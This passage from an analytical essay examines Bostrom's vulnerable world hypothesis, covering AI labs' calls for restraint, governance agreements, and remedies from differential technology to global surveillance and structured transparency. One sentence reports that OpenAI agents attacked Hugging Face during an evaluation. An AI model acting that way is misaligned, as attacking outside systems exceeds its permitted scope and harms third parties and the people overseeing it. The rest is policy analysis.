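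Calls for restraint can also be self-serving. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, accused Anthropic in 2025 of spreading fear to win rules that would protect it from competitors. UA.News reports that after a draft bill Anthropic was promoting in Congress became public in October 2026, one of the company's lobbyists promised changes, particularly on whether federal law would override state laws. Amodei now says that states should remain free to go further in most areas. The economist Alex Tabarrok is less suspicious, arguing that industries usually capture their regulators slowly and in private, whereas the debate over AI is public and most people are wary of the industry.

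Reed Albergotti, an editor at Semafor, points out that a slowdown could help the laboratories financially, because each new generation of models costs more to build. If so, their support for a slowdown is weak evidence that they are willing to make sacrifices, but they are also more likely to keep an agreement that is profitable. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, which makes its money selling chips to the competing developers, rejects the calls to slow down.

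This evidence comes from very few actors over less than a year, and they were responding to each other and to the same break-in, so four companies' endorsements are not four independent observations. The stakes have also been far below Bostrom's threshold. Even $500 billion of damage would be less than half a percent of one year's world output. Companies that cut corners over small dangers might be more careful with large ones, as Fudenberg and Koh's model suggests, or they might cut more corners because the prize is larger.

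### What governments have required

The US government could do more than anyone else to end a race among American companies, but President Trump has declined to do so. He met the September calls with skepticism and said that the country would not put on the brakes. His refusal fits a Type-2a account if he fears that China would gain, but he could also have refused because he dislikes regulation or wants faster growth. In August, however, his administration planned to vet the most advanced models before their wide release.

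Governments and companies have also made several agreements, with very different force.

| Measure | Participants | What they undertook | Penalty for failing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | 28 countries and the European Union | To cooperate on understanding AI risks | None |
| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | 16 companies at first | To set limits on risk and not to develop a model that would exceed them | None |
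| EU AI Act, adopted 2024 | Companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU | To assess and reduce serious risks and report incidents | Fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover |
| White House accord, September 2026 | Six American technology companies | To adopt internal controls and outside audits | None |
| US–China contacts, September 2026 | The two governments | To set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and hold talks | None |

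The Seoul commitments came closest to a general promise of restraint. Companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google agreed not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below their own thresholds. Anthropic's 2026 policy is hard to reconcile with that promise. No authority could make Anthropic keep it, and since the companies set their own thresholds, they could also change them.

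Since August 2026, the EU AI Act has let the European Commission demand information from developers of general-purpose models, fine them, and in serious cases restrict a model or take it off the market. But the law mainly covers models that companies offer in Europe, so a developer that used a powerful model only in its own laboratory, to build the next one, could escape most of it. Amodei worries most about that kind of use.

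California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require leading developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks, but largely let the companies decide what the plans contain. Thezvi observes that Anthropic wrote one framework to comply with the California law and kept its own policy alongside it, so a company can satisfy such a law without making its more ambitious goals subject to it.

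The White House accord is voluntary. Amodei says it advocates steps similar to his proposal for outside evaluators. In November he asked Congress for binding rules because he thinks only a law can make everyone comply. The rules would require risk assessments and independent audits, and would let a regulator block the training or release of any model that lacks adequate safeguards. Altman and Brockman's proposal does not specify what the government would do or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

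The United States and China have so far not agreed to any limits on AI. Amodei praises the incident hotline but also wants to keep restricting exports of advanced chips to China, so he is asking for both cooperation on safety and a lasting American lead. He accepts that any agreement with authoritarian governments would have to address secret cheating, the problem that helped defeat the Baruch Plan. The hotline could still be a useful beginning, as the Vienna Convention was for protecting the ozone layer, but it does not require either government to slow down.

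## Arguments over remedies other than surveillance

A company's pause or a hotline between two governments deals with one danger at a time, and lasts only while the parties keep it up. Bostrom asks what would protect the world from black balls in general, including those nobody has thought of. He considers four ways to stabilize a vulnerable world:

1. Restrict technological development.
2. Change motives, so that the world no longer has a large population with the usual human range of them.
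3. Build extremely effective preventive policing.
4. Build effective global governance.

Bostrom argues that restricting technology and changing people's motives offer only limited protection, so anyone who takes the hypothesis seriously must consider policing and global governance.

### What the elimination assumes

Bostrom wants a general ability to survive black balls, so a measure that dealt with nine dangers in ten would fail his test. It would still be very valuable to someone who expected the next black ball to come from one of a few fields. Bostrom accepts this in practice and suggests starting with partial measures. In biotechnology, for example, governments could track key equipment, make suppliers check their customers and improve whistleblower systems. He warns that such measures cover only some scenarios and may not work for long.

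Bostrom also considers each measure mostly by itself. Five independent measures that each cut a risk by 30 percent would together cut it by 83 percent, though none looks like a solution alone. That might be enough for a danger that lasts ten years, but it would help much less against a permanent one, because even a small remaining risk adds up over time.

Bostrom's comparison of remedies is also uneven, because he judges technology restrictions and changes in motives by what people could realistically achieve, but policing and governance by what they would do if they worked. He says that he discusses the difficulty of building strong policing and governance only a little, and their possible harms hardly at all, because both are well known. An equally idealized change in motives would also stabilize the world against most dangers, since nobody would want to attack or profit at others' expense.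 His argument by elimination therefore shows that very strong policing and governance would be enough for most vulnerabilities, but not whether they are any easier to achieve than the alternatives.

### Restricting technology

Bostrom defines technology so broadly that completely halting its development would mean ending almost all inventive activity everywhere, which he considers unrealistic and catastrophic in itself. Enforcing a halt would also require stopping every inventor in every country, which would take the policing and global governance that the halt was supposed to make unnecessary.

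Bostrom thinks narrow restrictions make more sense. His main example is laser enrichment of uranium. Any method that produces bomb material with less energy or in a smaller plant weakens a barrier to the spread of nuclear weapons, and he doubts that slightly cheaper nuclear power could make up for that. He thinks the world would probably be better off if enrichment became harder.

Governments can also restrict access to dangerous materials and equipment. Instead of letting anyone buy a machine that makes DNA, they could leave the work to a few closely monitored companies that make DNA to order. Restricting access can't work when the ingredients are everywhere, like the glass and metal in the easy nukes scenario. American laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens already have to vet their staff, but Bostrom points out that countries don't coordinate their rules, so someone with bad intentions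 can look for a country with laxer ones. The rules also concentrate on samples of microbes, although information and equipment increasingly matter more.

Bostrom calls censorship a stopgap at best, because others can rediscover what one group conceals. Most secrecy laws were meant for military and intelligence secrets, not for science in general. A 1951 American law lets defense agencies order patent applicants to keep their inventions secret, but it doesn't bind inventors who never apply. The argument among scientists over whether to publish certain bird flu research may have drawn more attention to the results than publication would have. Bostrom cautions that this record may be incomplete, because a completely successful effort to suppress a discovery might leave no public trace.

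### Putting protective inventions first

Differential technological development means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. Bostrom first proposed it in 2002 for existential risks and now extends it to lesser catastrophes. Even if people will eventually invent everything that can be invented, the order matters, because a vaccine does more good before an outbreak than after it. Society may also be better able to handle a dangerous invention that arrives later.

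Researchers sometimes defend dangerous work by saying that if they don't do it, someone else will. Bostrom replies that research would be a waste of money if it made no difference to the date of a discovery, and that even a month's difference can matter. Suppose a new technology brings a 1 percent risk of devastation each month until a defense arrives two years later. The total risk is 21.4 percent, but it falls to 20.6 percent if the technology arrives one month later and the defense still comes on the same date. With 1.2 billion lives at stake, the delay saves nearly ten million lives on average.

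Delaying a dangerous technology by a month only postpones the danger by a month if no defense is ever developed. Bostrom says that differential development cannot by itself solve a long-lasting vulnerability if means of protection are much harder to invent than means of destruction, or if destruction keeps the advantage no matter how advanced technology becomes.

It can also be hard to tell which technologies are protective. A missile shield makes a first strike more tempting, as in the safe first strike scenario, even though it sounds defensive. Suppose two rivals have 1,000 missiles each and one has a shield that stops 90 percent of incoming missiles. If the other side launches everything, 100 missiles get through. If the side with the shield strikes first and destroys all but 50 of its rival's missiles, only five get through in reply. Quieter missile submarines would make a first strike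 less tempting, although they are weapons.

### Mapping dangerous technologies in advance

Ćirković proposes a map of possible technologies that would show what each one depends on, like the "tech tree" in a strategy game. He offers it as an addition to Bostrom's proposals, not a criticism of them. He builds on "exploratory engineering", the study of techniques that known physics allows and that future engineers could plausibly achieve.

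One method he describes, from a study of the aerospace industry, ranks alternatives by several criteria, which may conflict, and allows for imprecise judgments. It would help planners choose among dangers already listed, but it would not help them identify one that nobody has imagined.

Ćirković considers the objection that the space of technologies is too big to map. The worst dangers might also work through society, for instance if advances in neurotechnology distorted public debate. He answers that experts have often been wrong about what is impossible. The philosopher Auguste Comte said that nobody would ever learn the chemical composition of distant stars, and in 1949 the mathematician John von Neumann thought that computers had reached their limits. Ćirković concludes that the burden of proof is on the skeptics. But Comte and von Neumann were experts who were confident about what was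 possible, so their mistakes are at least as good a reason to distrust a map of technologies as to try drawing one.

A good map could also be dangerous, because marking an easy weapon on it would show the apocalyptic residual where to look. Keeping the map secret would make it useless to the scientists it was supposed to guide. Szilard faces the same dilemma in the easy nukes scenario. Mapmakers could mark whole fields as dangerous without saying why, but scientists would then have to trust that the restrictions were justified.

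In a footnote, Ćirković adds that settling space would let people test risky technologies far from most of humanity, though he concedes that this will not happen soon. Distance would protect against accidents better than against attackers, who can travel.

### Defensive technology and who would pay for it

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, proposed a program he calls "d/acc" in his 2023 essay *My techno-optimism*. The "d" stands mainly for "defensive", but also for "decentralized" and "democratic". He wants inventors to speed up work on technologies that make defense easier than attack, such as better protection against airborne disease and more secure software. Bostrom treats protective technology as a useful supplement to strong institutions, whereas Buterin hopes that good defenses will let people stay safe without giving so much power to a central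 authority.

Defense against pathogens shows the appeal of remedies that do not require surveillance. If each infected person would infect three others, and cleaner indoor air cut transmission by 70 percent, each would infect only 0.9 others and the outbreak would shrink. Nobody would need to identify who released the pathogen or watch anyone beforehand. But the equipment would have to be in place almost everywhere, and it would do nothing against a pathogen that spread through food or water. No comparable defense exists against a nuclear explosion in a city.

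Nielsen sees considerable overlap between Buterin's program and Bostrom's principle, and thinks both leave the same problem unsolved. Bostrom appeals to researchers, funders and legislators who care about the long term. Nielsen would like self-interest to provide safety as well, but a company that makes a city's air safer can't easily charge everyone who benefits, so companies will invest too little in such protection.

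A standard economic remedy for an activity that harms others is to tax it by the amount of harm. Nielsen suggests considering an "AI danger tax" of this kind. Suppose a technology has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of killing 1.2 billion people. That averages 120,000 deaths a year, so at a million dollars a life the tax would be $120 billion a year. If the true chance were ten times lower, the tax should be $12 billion. Nobody can estimate the chance of an unprecedented disaster nearly that precisely. Nielsen notes that charging for future harms is harder than charging for present ones, that AI models can also bring large benefits to outsiders, and that anonymous groups with no money may also release models. He is also uneasy about answering every technological danger with more technology, because this transfers power to the people who build it.

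### Resilience

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a different case for decentralized protection in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to change society over decades, as electricity did, because people and institutions adapt slowly. Since nobody can foresee every danger, they want governments to focus on resilience, the ability to limit damage and recover from it. They oppose policies that would keep powerful AI in the hands of a few developers, arguing that such policies are hard to enforce, concentrate power and create single points of failure. For example, they would rely more on email filters and secure accounts to protect people from fraudulent emails written by AI than on the AI's refusal to write them.

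Their subject is AI, but resilience can also determine whether a shock meets Bostrom's threshold for devastation. A fall of more than half in world output counts only if it lasts for over a decade, so it would not count if stored food, spare parts and the ability to run equipment by hand brought recovery within eight years. Resilience is also the most direct remedy for Manheim's fragile world, in which many small efficiencies make a system easy to break. It would help less against a pathogen that killed a billion people in a few months.

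Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is weaker if a technology can be dangerous before it has spread. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were taking part in an OpenAI evaluation, so other businesses' slow adoption of AI offered no protection.

The table sets out what mapping, defensive technology and resilience could plausibly do against each type of vulnerability.

| Remedy | Type-1 (easy destruction) | Type-2a (a few powerful actors) | Type-2b (very many weak actors) | Type-0 (hidden risk) |
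|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mapping | Early warning, but possibly for attackers too | Could prompt talks or start a race | Warning before industries depend on a technology | Most useful here, if experts can see the risk |
| Defensive technology | Good against some pathogens, poor against nuclear explosions | Helps if it protects the ability to retaliate | Very good if it includes a cheap, harmless substitute | Little, because nobody knows what to defend against |
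| Resilience | Limits damage from scattered attacks | Little in an all-out war | More time to adapt | Helps only if the accident leaves survivors |

### Changing motives

Shrinking the apocalyptic residual would do little against most Type-1 vulnerabilities, because a few remaining members could be enough to cause a catastrophe. Ćirković still recommends research into deradicalization, which might gain time. He suspects, though he admits this is an intuition, that people radicalized by totalitarian rule would be easier to deradicalize, because their opposition to it suggests an underlying moral sense.

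Bostrom's example of a Type-2b vulnerability is an action that saves each person who takes it X percent of their annual income but devastates civilization if half the world's people take it. More people take the action as X rises, and he guesses that a saving of less than 1 percent might be enough to tempt half the world.

Suppose a gain of 1 percent of income, or $200 for someone who earns $20,000 a year, is enough to tempt half of people to use a destructive technology. If people became twice as altruistic, it would take 2 percent, or $400. That change would save civilization only if the technology offered a gain between 1 and 2 percent, because technologies that offer less were already safe and those that offer more would still cause devastation.

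The number of dangerous cases in that band depends on how likely gains of different sizes are. If every gain from 1 to 100 percent is equally likely, doubling altruism prevents about 1 percent of the disasters. If the probability is spread evenly over orders of magnitude, as in Bostrom's reasoning about the residual, it prevents about 15 percent.

This result depends heavily on the sharp threshold in the example, where devastation occurs only if at least half the world joins in. Many real harms grow gradually. Suppose people differ widely in what it takes to tempt them, so that a gain of 1 percent tempts half the world and a gain of 10 percent tempts 84 percent. If everyone became twice as hard to tempt, a gain of 10 percent would tempt 76 percent. This would make no difference in Bostrom's example, because more than half would still join in, but it would cut greenhouse gas emissions by about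 a tenth. More altruism would therefore help modestly in a wide range of cases.

Reducing what people gain from a damaging action may be easier than changing their motives. If a harmless substitute becomes cheaper, the damaging action no longer brings a net gain, and people can avoid it without being altruistic. Differential technological development is most promising as a way to produce such substitutes. A tax could also cancel the gain, but it would need international agreement, because a country that refused to impose it would leave its own citizens better off.

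Type-2a vulnerabilities depend on far fewer people. Bostrom thinks that making a few powerful governments more peaceful would be difficult, but easier than reforming almost everyone in the apocalyptic residual. He adds that a small increase in benevolence among many people could help indirectly, by making a society cooperative enough to support stronger institutions.

He makes an exception for "extreme forms of worldwide re-engineering of human nature", which could in theory change motives enough. Liedo and Rueda (2021), in *In Defense of Posthuman Vulnerability*, allow that technology might make people more inclined to care for one another. But they point out that social arrangements, such as family care and cooperative economies, have historically done the most to protect the vulnerable. They also report fears that enhancing some people would create new hierarchies and even violent conflict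 with the unenhanced, which could give people new motives for destruction.

Ćirković lists Liedo and Rueda's article among the critical discussions of Bostrom's proposals, but it defends a moderate form of transhumanism, the movement to improve human abilities through technology. It mentions the hypothesis in a footnote, as a separate matter. Liedo and Rueda's distinction between the frailty everyone shares and the extra dangers some people face because of their circumstances is still useful here. In a Type-2b case, the people who gain most from a harmful action may be the least exposed to its effects, which gives them less reason to stop.

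### Why policing needs global governance

In a Type-2a vulnerability, governments themselves have the weapons and the motive, so a state's control over its own people does not restrain the state. Bostrom thinks stronger control might make matters worse, because the bloodiest wars between states have depended on governments that could tax, conscript and persuade their populations very effectively. Better monitoring might instead make arms treaties easier to verify, but he finds it equally plausible that the overall effect would be more danger, unless states also had a reliable way to settle disputes.

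Bostrom says that effective global governance would make the solution "trivial". A world authority would order every state to dismantle its nuclear weapons, then either inspect as intrusively as necessary or keep its own arsenal in case a state tried to rearm. This is trivial only because Bostrom has assumed an authority that every state obeys, and the Baruch Plan failed because there was no such authority.

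Global governance would also matter for the other types of vulnerability. If one person could start a pandemic that killed billions, a single country that failed to prevent this would endanger every other. Bostrom compares such a country to a failed state that shelters pirates. In a Type-2b case, some governments would leave the costly work to others. But his argument supports giving a world authority only the power to solve the gravest problems, such as wars between great powers and races to build weapons of mass destruction, not the power to manage trade, taxes or schools.

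Lewis-Jones (2025), in *Addressing humanity's failure to establish existential security*, surveys proposals for world government as an answer to nuclear danger, but mainly recommends the less drastic course of restoring relations between the great powers and moving toward "common security", the idea that rivals can be safe only together. This would make nuclear war less likely, but it would not meet Bostrom's standard, because relations can worsen again while the weapons remain.

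*The Time of Perils* (2025) argues that, according to several prominent theories of international relations, humanity will probably unite under a world system of governance if it doesn't go extinct first. If so, part of the semi-anarchic default condition would end even if no one acted on the hypothesis, and the danger would lie in the years before then. But the paper uses "world system of governance" to mean institutions and norms that settle disputes, build trust and reduce competition over security. Such a system could still be unable to stop a great power that had a strong reason to cheat.

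### One dominant superpower

Bostrom says that, as far as the hypothesis is concerned, it would "theoretically be satisfactory" if one superpower became strong enough to impose a solution on the rest of the world in a sufficiently dire emergency. This follows from his definitions, because states face a coordination problem only if several of them can decide independently, and a power that can overrule the others removes the problem. He adds that the hypothesis does not by itself require this power to use only legitimate means. He is describing the minimum needed to prevent devastation, and does not say that such a world would be just.

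Seeking dominance would be dangerous. A rival that expected to lose its independence might attack while it still could, and two states that both sought dominance would be in the kind of race that global governance is meant to stop. A lead in weapons might also not be enough to achieve dominance. The United States was the only nuclear power from 1945 to 1949 but could not get the Soviet Union to accept its plan for atomic energy.

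Dominance can also fade, as it has for every past empire, while a permanent vulnerability needs permanent stabilization. Even while dominance lasted, nobody could restrain the dominant power if it misjudged a dangerous technology, so it could prevent a race and still accidentally cause a Type-0 disaster.

### A single point of failure

The best-known objections to a world government are in Bostrom's own article. It would be a single point of failure. If a harmful ideology or a special interest captured it, the rulers might never allow experiments that could reveal a better way, and political progress could end. The world would also lose useful competition and diversity among states. A global institution would be further from its citizens than a national one, so some people might see it as less legitimate, and it could become rigid or drift from the public interest.

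Bad governments have so far had neighbors that could defeat them, shelter their refugees or show that people elsewhere lived better. In *Politics Among Nations*, the political scientist Hans Morgenthau argued that modern weapons, transport and communications had made it technically possible to conquer the whole world and keep it conquered, which ancient empires could not do. The economist Bryan Caplan wrote in 2008 that "perhaps an eternity of totalitarianism would be worse than extinction".

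One reply is that a world authority could have a narrow mandate. In his 2014 book, Bostrom suggested that a singleton might limit itself to enforcing certain treaty rules. But an institution strong enough to disarm any state would also be strong enough to ignore its mandate. Dividing its powers, for example by letting it inspect but leaving enforcement to national armies, would make abuse harder but bring back the original weakness, since a great power could refuse to enforce a decision against itself.

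Bostrom also names benefits of a world authority that are unrelated to black balls, including fewer wars, lower military spending and more trade. These count in its favor even if the hypothesis is false, but substantial international cooperation can provide some of them without such an authority.

The disagreement depends on how likely devastation and permanent tyranny are and how bad each would be. As a rough illustration, suppose that the hypothesis has a 20 percent chance of being true, that devastation would then be certain under present arrangements, and that a world authority would prevent it. The authority would remove a 20 percent risk of devastation. If it also brought a 4 percent risk of permanent tyranny, it would be worth having only if permanent tyranny were less than five times as bad as devastation. Many people would think tyranny worse than that, but if the alternative were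 extinction, few besides Caplan would hesitate to accept the authority.

### Whose security

Some critics object to the thinking behind such remedies. Sears (2020), in *Existential Security*, argues that governments should make the survival of humankind the aim of security policy, because treating threats to all of humanity as matters of national security could make them worse. This fits Bostrom's account of Type-2a vulnerabilities, in which each state endangers everyone by trying to protect itself, so on this point Sears supports Bostrom more than he criticizes him.

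In *Existential security*, Hobson and Corry (2023) start from Sears's proposal but are much more suspicious. They call Bostrom's hypothesis the most dramatic sign so far of where an uncritical embrace of security thinking can lead. They warn that the word "humanity" hides great differences in who causes extreme risks and who suffers from them. People who claimed to speak for humanity or civilization have excluded others as "savages" and used violence against them. Hobson and Corry fear that in practice a global security elite would make the decisions, and that its power would extend existing hierarchies among states.

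They also distinguish a threat, which is direct and looming, from a risk, which may be distant and uncertain. Governments have traditionally claimed exceptional powers to meet threats. If risks justify the same powers, it is hard to see what would limit them. The problem is especially serious under the vulnerable world hypothesis, because the urn could always hold another black ball, so nobody could ever declare the emergency over.

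Ćirković replies that Hobson and Corry partly misunderstand Bostrom, because the measures Bostrom describes become more open to totalitarian misuse only in proportion to the size of the threat. Bostrom also leaves open whether the world should, on balance, adopt them. But proportionality protects against misuse only if someone trustworthy assesses the threat, and Hobson and Corry ask who that would be.

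Their objection is weaker as a defense of the present system. A few nuclear states already make decisions that could kill people everywhere, most of whom have no vote in them. A world authority in which weaker states had real power might answer to more of humanity. Its members could, for example, publish a list of forbidden technologies and require a large majority of states to renew each entry every few years. This rule would keep emergencies from lasting forever, but it would be slow and could not cover a black ball that nobody had yet listed.

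## Arguments over surveillance

A list of forbidden technologies can't include a weapon that nobody has thought of yet. Surveillance avoids this problem, because police who can see what everyone is doing can act against a new danger as soon as they know what preparations for it look like. Bostrom therefore treats extremely effective preventive policing as the general remedy for Type-1 vulnerabilities. He illustrates it with an imagined system, the High-tech Panopticon, which is the most criticized part of his article.

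### The freedom tag

The original Panopticon was a prison that the philosopher Jeremy Bentham designed in the late eighteenth century. A guard in a central tower could look into any cell, and the prisoners never knew when he was looking. In Bostrom's version, everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with microphones and cameras that point in several directions. The tag continuously encrypts and uploads sound and video, and AI software classifies the wearer's activities, hand movements and nearby objects.

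If the software finds something suspicious, it sends the feed to a "patriot monitoring station", a vast office complex that operates day and night. A "freedom officer" there watches the screens and listens through headphones. The officer can talk to the wearer through the tag, ask for an explanation or a better view, or send an inspector, a police unit or a drone. Police arrest the few people who carry on after repeated warnings. People may take the tag off only in places that other sensors monitor, which include most buildings and vehicles.

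The system's privacy safeguards include software that blurs intimate body parts and can hide faces and name tags until investigators need them. Other software and human overseers watch the officers to prevent abuse. Bostrom says in a note that he chose the Orwellian names to remind readers of all the ways someone could use such a system. He offers the details only as illustrations, and adds that smart glasses could do the same job.

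He also suggests that the public could do some of the watching. The system would send an anonymized feed to 100 random citizens, who would have a duty to watch it and vote. It would send the feed and the wearer's identity to the authorities only if at least ten of them thought it deserved a closer look. If each viewer had a 5 percent chance of finding an innocent scene suspicious, the panel would pass it on about 3 percent of the time. If each had a 20 percent chance of finding a real plot suspicious, the panel would pass it on more than 99 percent of the time. But a recording of someone building a simple weapon would also show the viewers how to build one.

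### What it would cost

Bostrom thinks the system may soon be affordable, because cameras, data storage and computing keep getting cheaper. He says that if the cost fell to about $140 per person per year, governments could monitor the whole world for less than 1 percent of world GDP. He doesn't estimate what the tags, networks and officers would cost.

Whether $140 per person is less than 1 percent of world GDP depends on how GDP is measured, since the claim is true only if the world produces more than $14,000 per person. In 2019, the cost for about 7.7 billion people would have been about $1.08 trillion. That was 1.2 percent of world GDP at market exchange rates (about $88 trillion) and 0.8 percent at purchasing power parity (about $135 trillion), which adjusts for lower prices in poorer countries. The cost for today's 8.2 billion people would be about $1.15 trillion, but growth and inflation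 have raised output at market rates to roughly $14,000 per person. The claim is therefore now about right at market rates and clearly right at purchasing power parity.

The distribution of the cost matters more than the exact percentage. Monitoring at $140 per person would take less than a fifth of 1 percent of GDP in a country that produces $80,000 per person, but 14 percent in one that produces $1,000. An attacker could strike from either, so rich countries would have to pay for the monitoring of poor ones.

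A budget of 38 cents per person per day also pays for little human judgment unless the software rarely raises an alarm. Suppose each alarm takes an officer five minutes. With one alarm per person per year, the world would need about 380,000 full-time officers. With one a week, it would need about 20 million, and paying them $20,000 a year each would take a third of the budget.

Bostrom adds that at $140 the system would plausibly save money even if nobody ever drew a black ball, because it could nearly eliminate many kinds of crime and reduce spending on police, courts and prisons. But it would save this money only if the authorities routinely used it against ordinary crime. His argument from black balls supports only the power to stop acts that almost everyone condemns, so the version that saves money would need much broader powers than the one he argues for.

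### Why it would have to exist beforehand

If a weapon is easy to make, governments cannot restrict its materials or deter every attacker, so police have to stop each attacker during the preparations. According to Bostrom, a reliable system for this would take many years to build, even after the public had agreed to it, but there might be only hours or days of warning.

Bostrom grants that interception might not always work. Whether it does depends on how long the preparations take, how visible they are, and whether anyone can distinguish them from behavior that should stay legal. He still thinks that a state making full use of 2019 technology could stabilize a considerable part of the range of Type-1 vulnerabilities.

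Bostrom's own scenarios suggest that expecting surveillance to stop mass-casualty attacks is optimistic. In the "easy nukes" case, a person might assemble a bomb from glass, metal and a battery in a few minutes. If the police take ten minutes to arrive, they have to act when someone is only carrying a window pane. In the "moderately easy bio-doom" case, the police have a year, but five people secretly making a pathogen may look the same as five doing legitimate laboratory work.

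The share of attacks that police must stop depends on the weapon. Suppose that 8,200 people, one in a million of the world's population, each try to destroy a city, and the police stop 99 percent of them. The other 82 attacks might kill 12 million people, an appalling disaster but only about a hundredth of Bostrom's threshold for deaths. If a single release of a pathogen could reach that threshold, stopping 99 percent of attempts would not prevent catastrophe. To keep the chance of even one success below 1 percent, the police could miss no more than about one attempt in 820,000.

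Police who must not miss anyone have to accept many false alarms. If the software wrongly flagged one person in a thousand each year, it would flag 8.2 million innocent people along with at most 8,200 plotters. Bostrom describes an extreme form of this problem, in which governments without universal monitoring might imprison anyone who seemed, on unreliable indicators, to have more than a 1 percent chance of attempting to destroy a city. He expects that if a few great cities were destroyed, the public would strongly support imprisoning a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. With 8,200 plotters, that would put 820,000 innocent people in prison.

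The tag is less harsh than prison, because an officer can look again before anyone makes an arrest. Bostrom mentions two milder versions of this policy: governments could bar suspects from the necessary equipment, or require only people on a long list of "individuals of heightened concern" to wear tags. Neither would stop an attacker whom nobody had suspected.

Surveillance matters much less for the other types of vulnerability. Emissions take years to accumulate, so a government can punish polluters afterward and tolerate a few who escape. Bostrom imagines one Type-2b case that might require more surveillance, a "runaway mob" that grows by killing everyone it meets who refuses to join. Some new way of organizing crime might have a similar effect on a larger scale. Ćirković goes further and suggests that a totalitarian state would arguably be most successful against Type-2b dangers, because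 it would notice anything that many people did over a long period.

### How such a system might arrive

Bostrom describes two ways the world might adopt something like the Panopticon. It might drift there without any great shock, as people accept one convenience after another. He mentions targeted advertising, individual pricing, the prevention of child abuse and small terrorist attacks, and, for authoritarian governments, the suppression of opposition. Alternatively, a clear Type-1 danger might frighten states into a crash program. He fears that without a spectacular warning, the will to prevent a danger might never appear.

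He already sees a faster and stronger trend toward state surveillance than toward global governance, at least in the physical world. Encryption makes the future of online surveillance harder to predict, but the freedom tag would make encryption almost irrelevant because its cameras could see what people typed and what appeared on their screens.

### Keeping the system on standby

A government could also build the surveillance system without fully using it. Bostrom thinks this could in theory protect the world against a Type-1 vulnerability while avoiding some of the harm of constant surveillance. By his definition, a world with this capacity would no longer meet one part of the semi-anarchic default condition, even if the system was mostly idle.

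Keeping a surveillance system on standby would be difficult. If there were only hours of warning, billions of people would need to have working tags within reach already. Operators would also have good reasons to run the system regularly on a large scale, since they would otherwise get little practice and, as Bostrom himself notes, some faults show up only after a period of normal operation. Regular use would bring back much of the harm that standby is meant to avoid. An attacker who had finished a weapon before the system was turned on might do nothing suspicious until it was too late.

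### Turnkey totalitarianism

The phrase "turnkey totalitarianism" describes a surveillance system that a future ruler could switch on to control a whole population. Bostrom accepts that his standby system would create this risk, even if its builders never meant it to be used that way. He quotes a 2013 warning from the writer Julian Sanchez.

Sanchez imagines compulsory cameras in people's homes, which officials can activate only with a warrant, and supposes that officials obey the law scrupulously for many years. Sanchez says the system would still be hard to dismantle, and too powerful a means of control if people who would use it against the public ever took charge of it. Even people without bad intentions might do so, out of panic or too much confidence in their own ability to judge the public good in secret.

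The argument holds even if no one abuses the system in its early years, because a good record gives little reassurance about the next government. If the wrong people had a one in a thousand chance of taking control each year, the chance over a century would be about 10 percent. The builders could not plan to dismantle the system after a few safe decades, because the urn might still hold a black ball.

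Bostrom gives three replies. First, better design could make the system harder to abuse. Second, a careful project begun in calm times might reduce the risk of totalitarianism if it kept a frightened government from building a more dangerous one during a crisis. Third, some extra risk of totalitarianism might be worth accepting for protection against Type-1 threats.

The argument about calm times assumes that careful people would still control the early system when the crisis came. A frightened government that inherited a complete camera network could remove its safeguards much faster than it could build a network from nothing. Building the system early would help only if its safeguards were hard to remove, so this argument depends on the one about design.

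### Structured transparency

Bostrom calls the better design "structured transparency". Several independent parties would have to give permission before the system could operate. Each decision-maker would see only the information needed for their decision, with names and other details removed where possible. Bostrom thinks there may be no fundamental technical barrier to a system that does its job well and is also "somewhat resistant" to other uses.

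Cryptographers already know how to share control in this way. They can split a digital key among seven holders so that any five can use it together but any four cannot. If each holder independently had a 10 percent chance of being corrupt, the chance of at least five corrupt holders would be about one in 5,700. But the holders may not be independent. If there is a 5 percent chance that a coup or a popular ideology wins over all seven at once, the system has at least a 5 percent chance of falling into the wrong hands, however good the cryptography is. Requiring five holders to agree protects against abuse, but it also lets any three block the system during a real emergency.

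Cryptography can also limit what officials see. Suppose the police believe that one gang robbed four banks, and they want to know which phones were near all four. They would usually collect a list of every phone near each bank, which exposes thousands of innocent people. The computer scientists Aaron Segal, Bryan Ford and Joan Feigenbaum worked out how to compare encrypted lists so that the police learn only which numbers appear on all of them. This finds the robbers just as well and reveals far less, so more privacy does not always mean less security.

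Detecting an unknown black ball is harder than the phone example, in which the police know exactly what they are looking for. The software would need a description of what preparations for a new weapon look like, and the people who wrote or checked that description would learn a good deal about how to make the weapon, so the surveillance agency would face Szilard's dilemma over secrecy.

Bostrom admits that nobody knows how likely such a design is to work in practice. Someone might subvert a well-meant project while building it. Even a system that worked perfectly might inspire other countries to build their own without democratic safeguards.

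### The Ye Wenjie effect

The safeguards Bostrom describes are meant to stop officials from abusing surveillance, but Ćirković worries about what surveillance would do to the people under it. His example is Ye Wenjie, a character in the novel *The Three-Body Problem*, who sees Red Guards beat her father to death during China's Cultural Revolution. The authorities brand her a traitor and send her to a labor brigade, but the military later recruits her to work at a secret radio base. When a message arrives from another planet warning humanity to stay silent, she answers it and invites the aliens to invade.

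Ćirković argues that totalitarianism radicalizes a significant fraction of the apocalyptic residual, and he calls this the "Ye Wenjie effect". It covers people who absorb a regime's nihilism as well as those who come to despise humanity because of what it did to them. In his view, this creates a vicious circle in which surveillance and policing gradually grow into creeping totalitarianism, which radicalizes more people. The larger residual makes the world more vulnerable, which gives governments a reason to add more surveillance.

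Whether surveillance would defeat itself by provoking more attackers depends on how many more it provokes. Bostrom assumes that a new weapon might require anywhere from one attacker to thousands, with each order of magnitude equally likely. On that assumption, a system that stopped nine in ten attackers would cut the risk by only about a quarter. If repression also doubled the number of attackers who got through, the system would lose about 30 percent of that benefit. If repression multiplied that number by ten, the whole benefit would disappear.

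Nobody has shown that repression has an effect anywhere near that large. Hundreds of millions of people lived under totalitarian governments in the twentieth century, and very few of them seem to have wanted to end civilization, although none had an easy way to do it. Ćirković's evidence comes mostly from the novel, which only partly supports his argument. Ye's main collaborator is an American billionaire who turned against humanity because of radical environmentalism, not because he lived under a dictatorship.

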